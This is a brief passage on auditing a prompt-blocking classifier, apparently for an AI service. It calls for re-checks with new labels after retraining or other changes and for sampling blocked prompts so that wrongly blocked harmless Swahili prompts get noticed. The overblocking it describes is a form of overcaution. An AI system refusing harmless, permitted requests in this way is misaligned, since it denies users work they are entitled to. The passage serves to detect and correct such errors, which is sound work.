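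An operator therefore has to repeat the audit with new labels after any change to the classifier, the language software or the traffic. The procedure in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* also calls for a new check after every round of retraining, because retraining sometimes makes a model worse. The new sample has to include prompts the operator now blocks, because otherwise nobody will notice when most of the blocked Swahili prompts are harmless.
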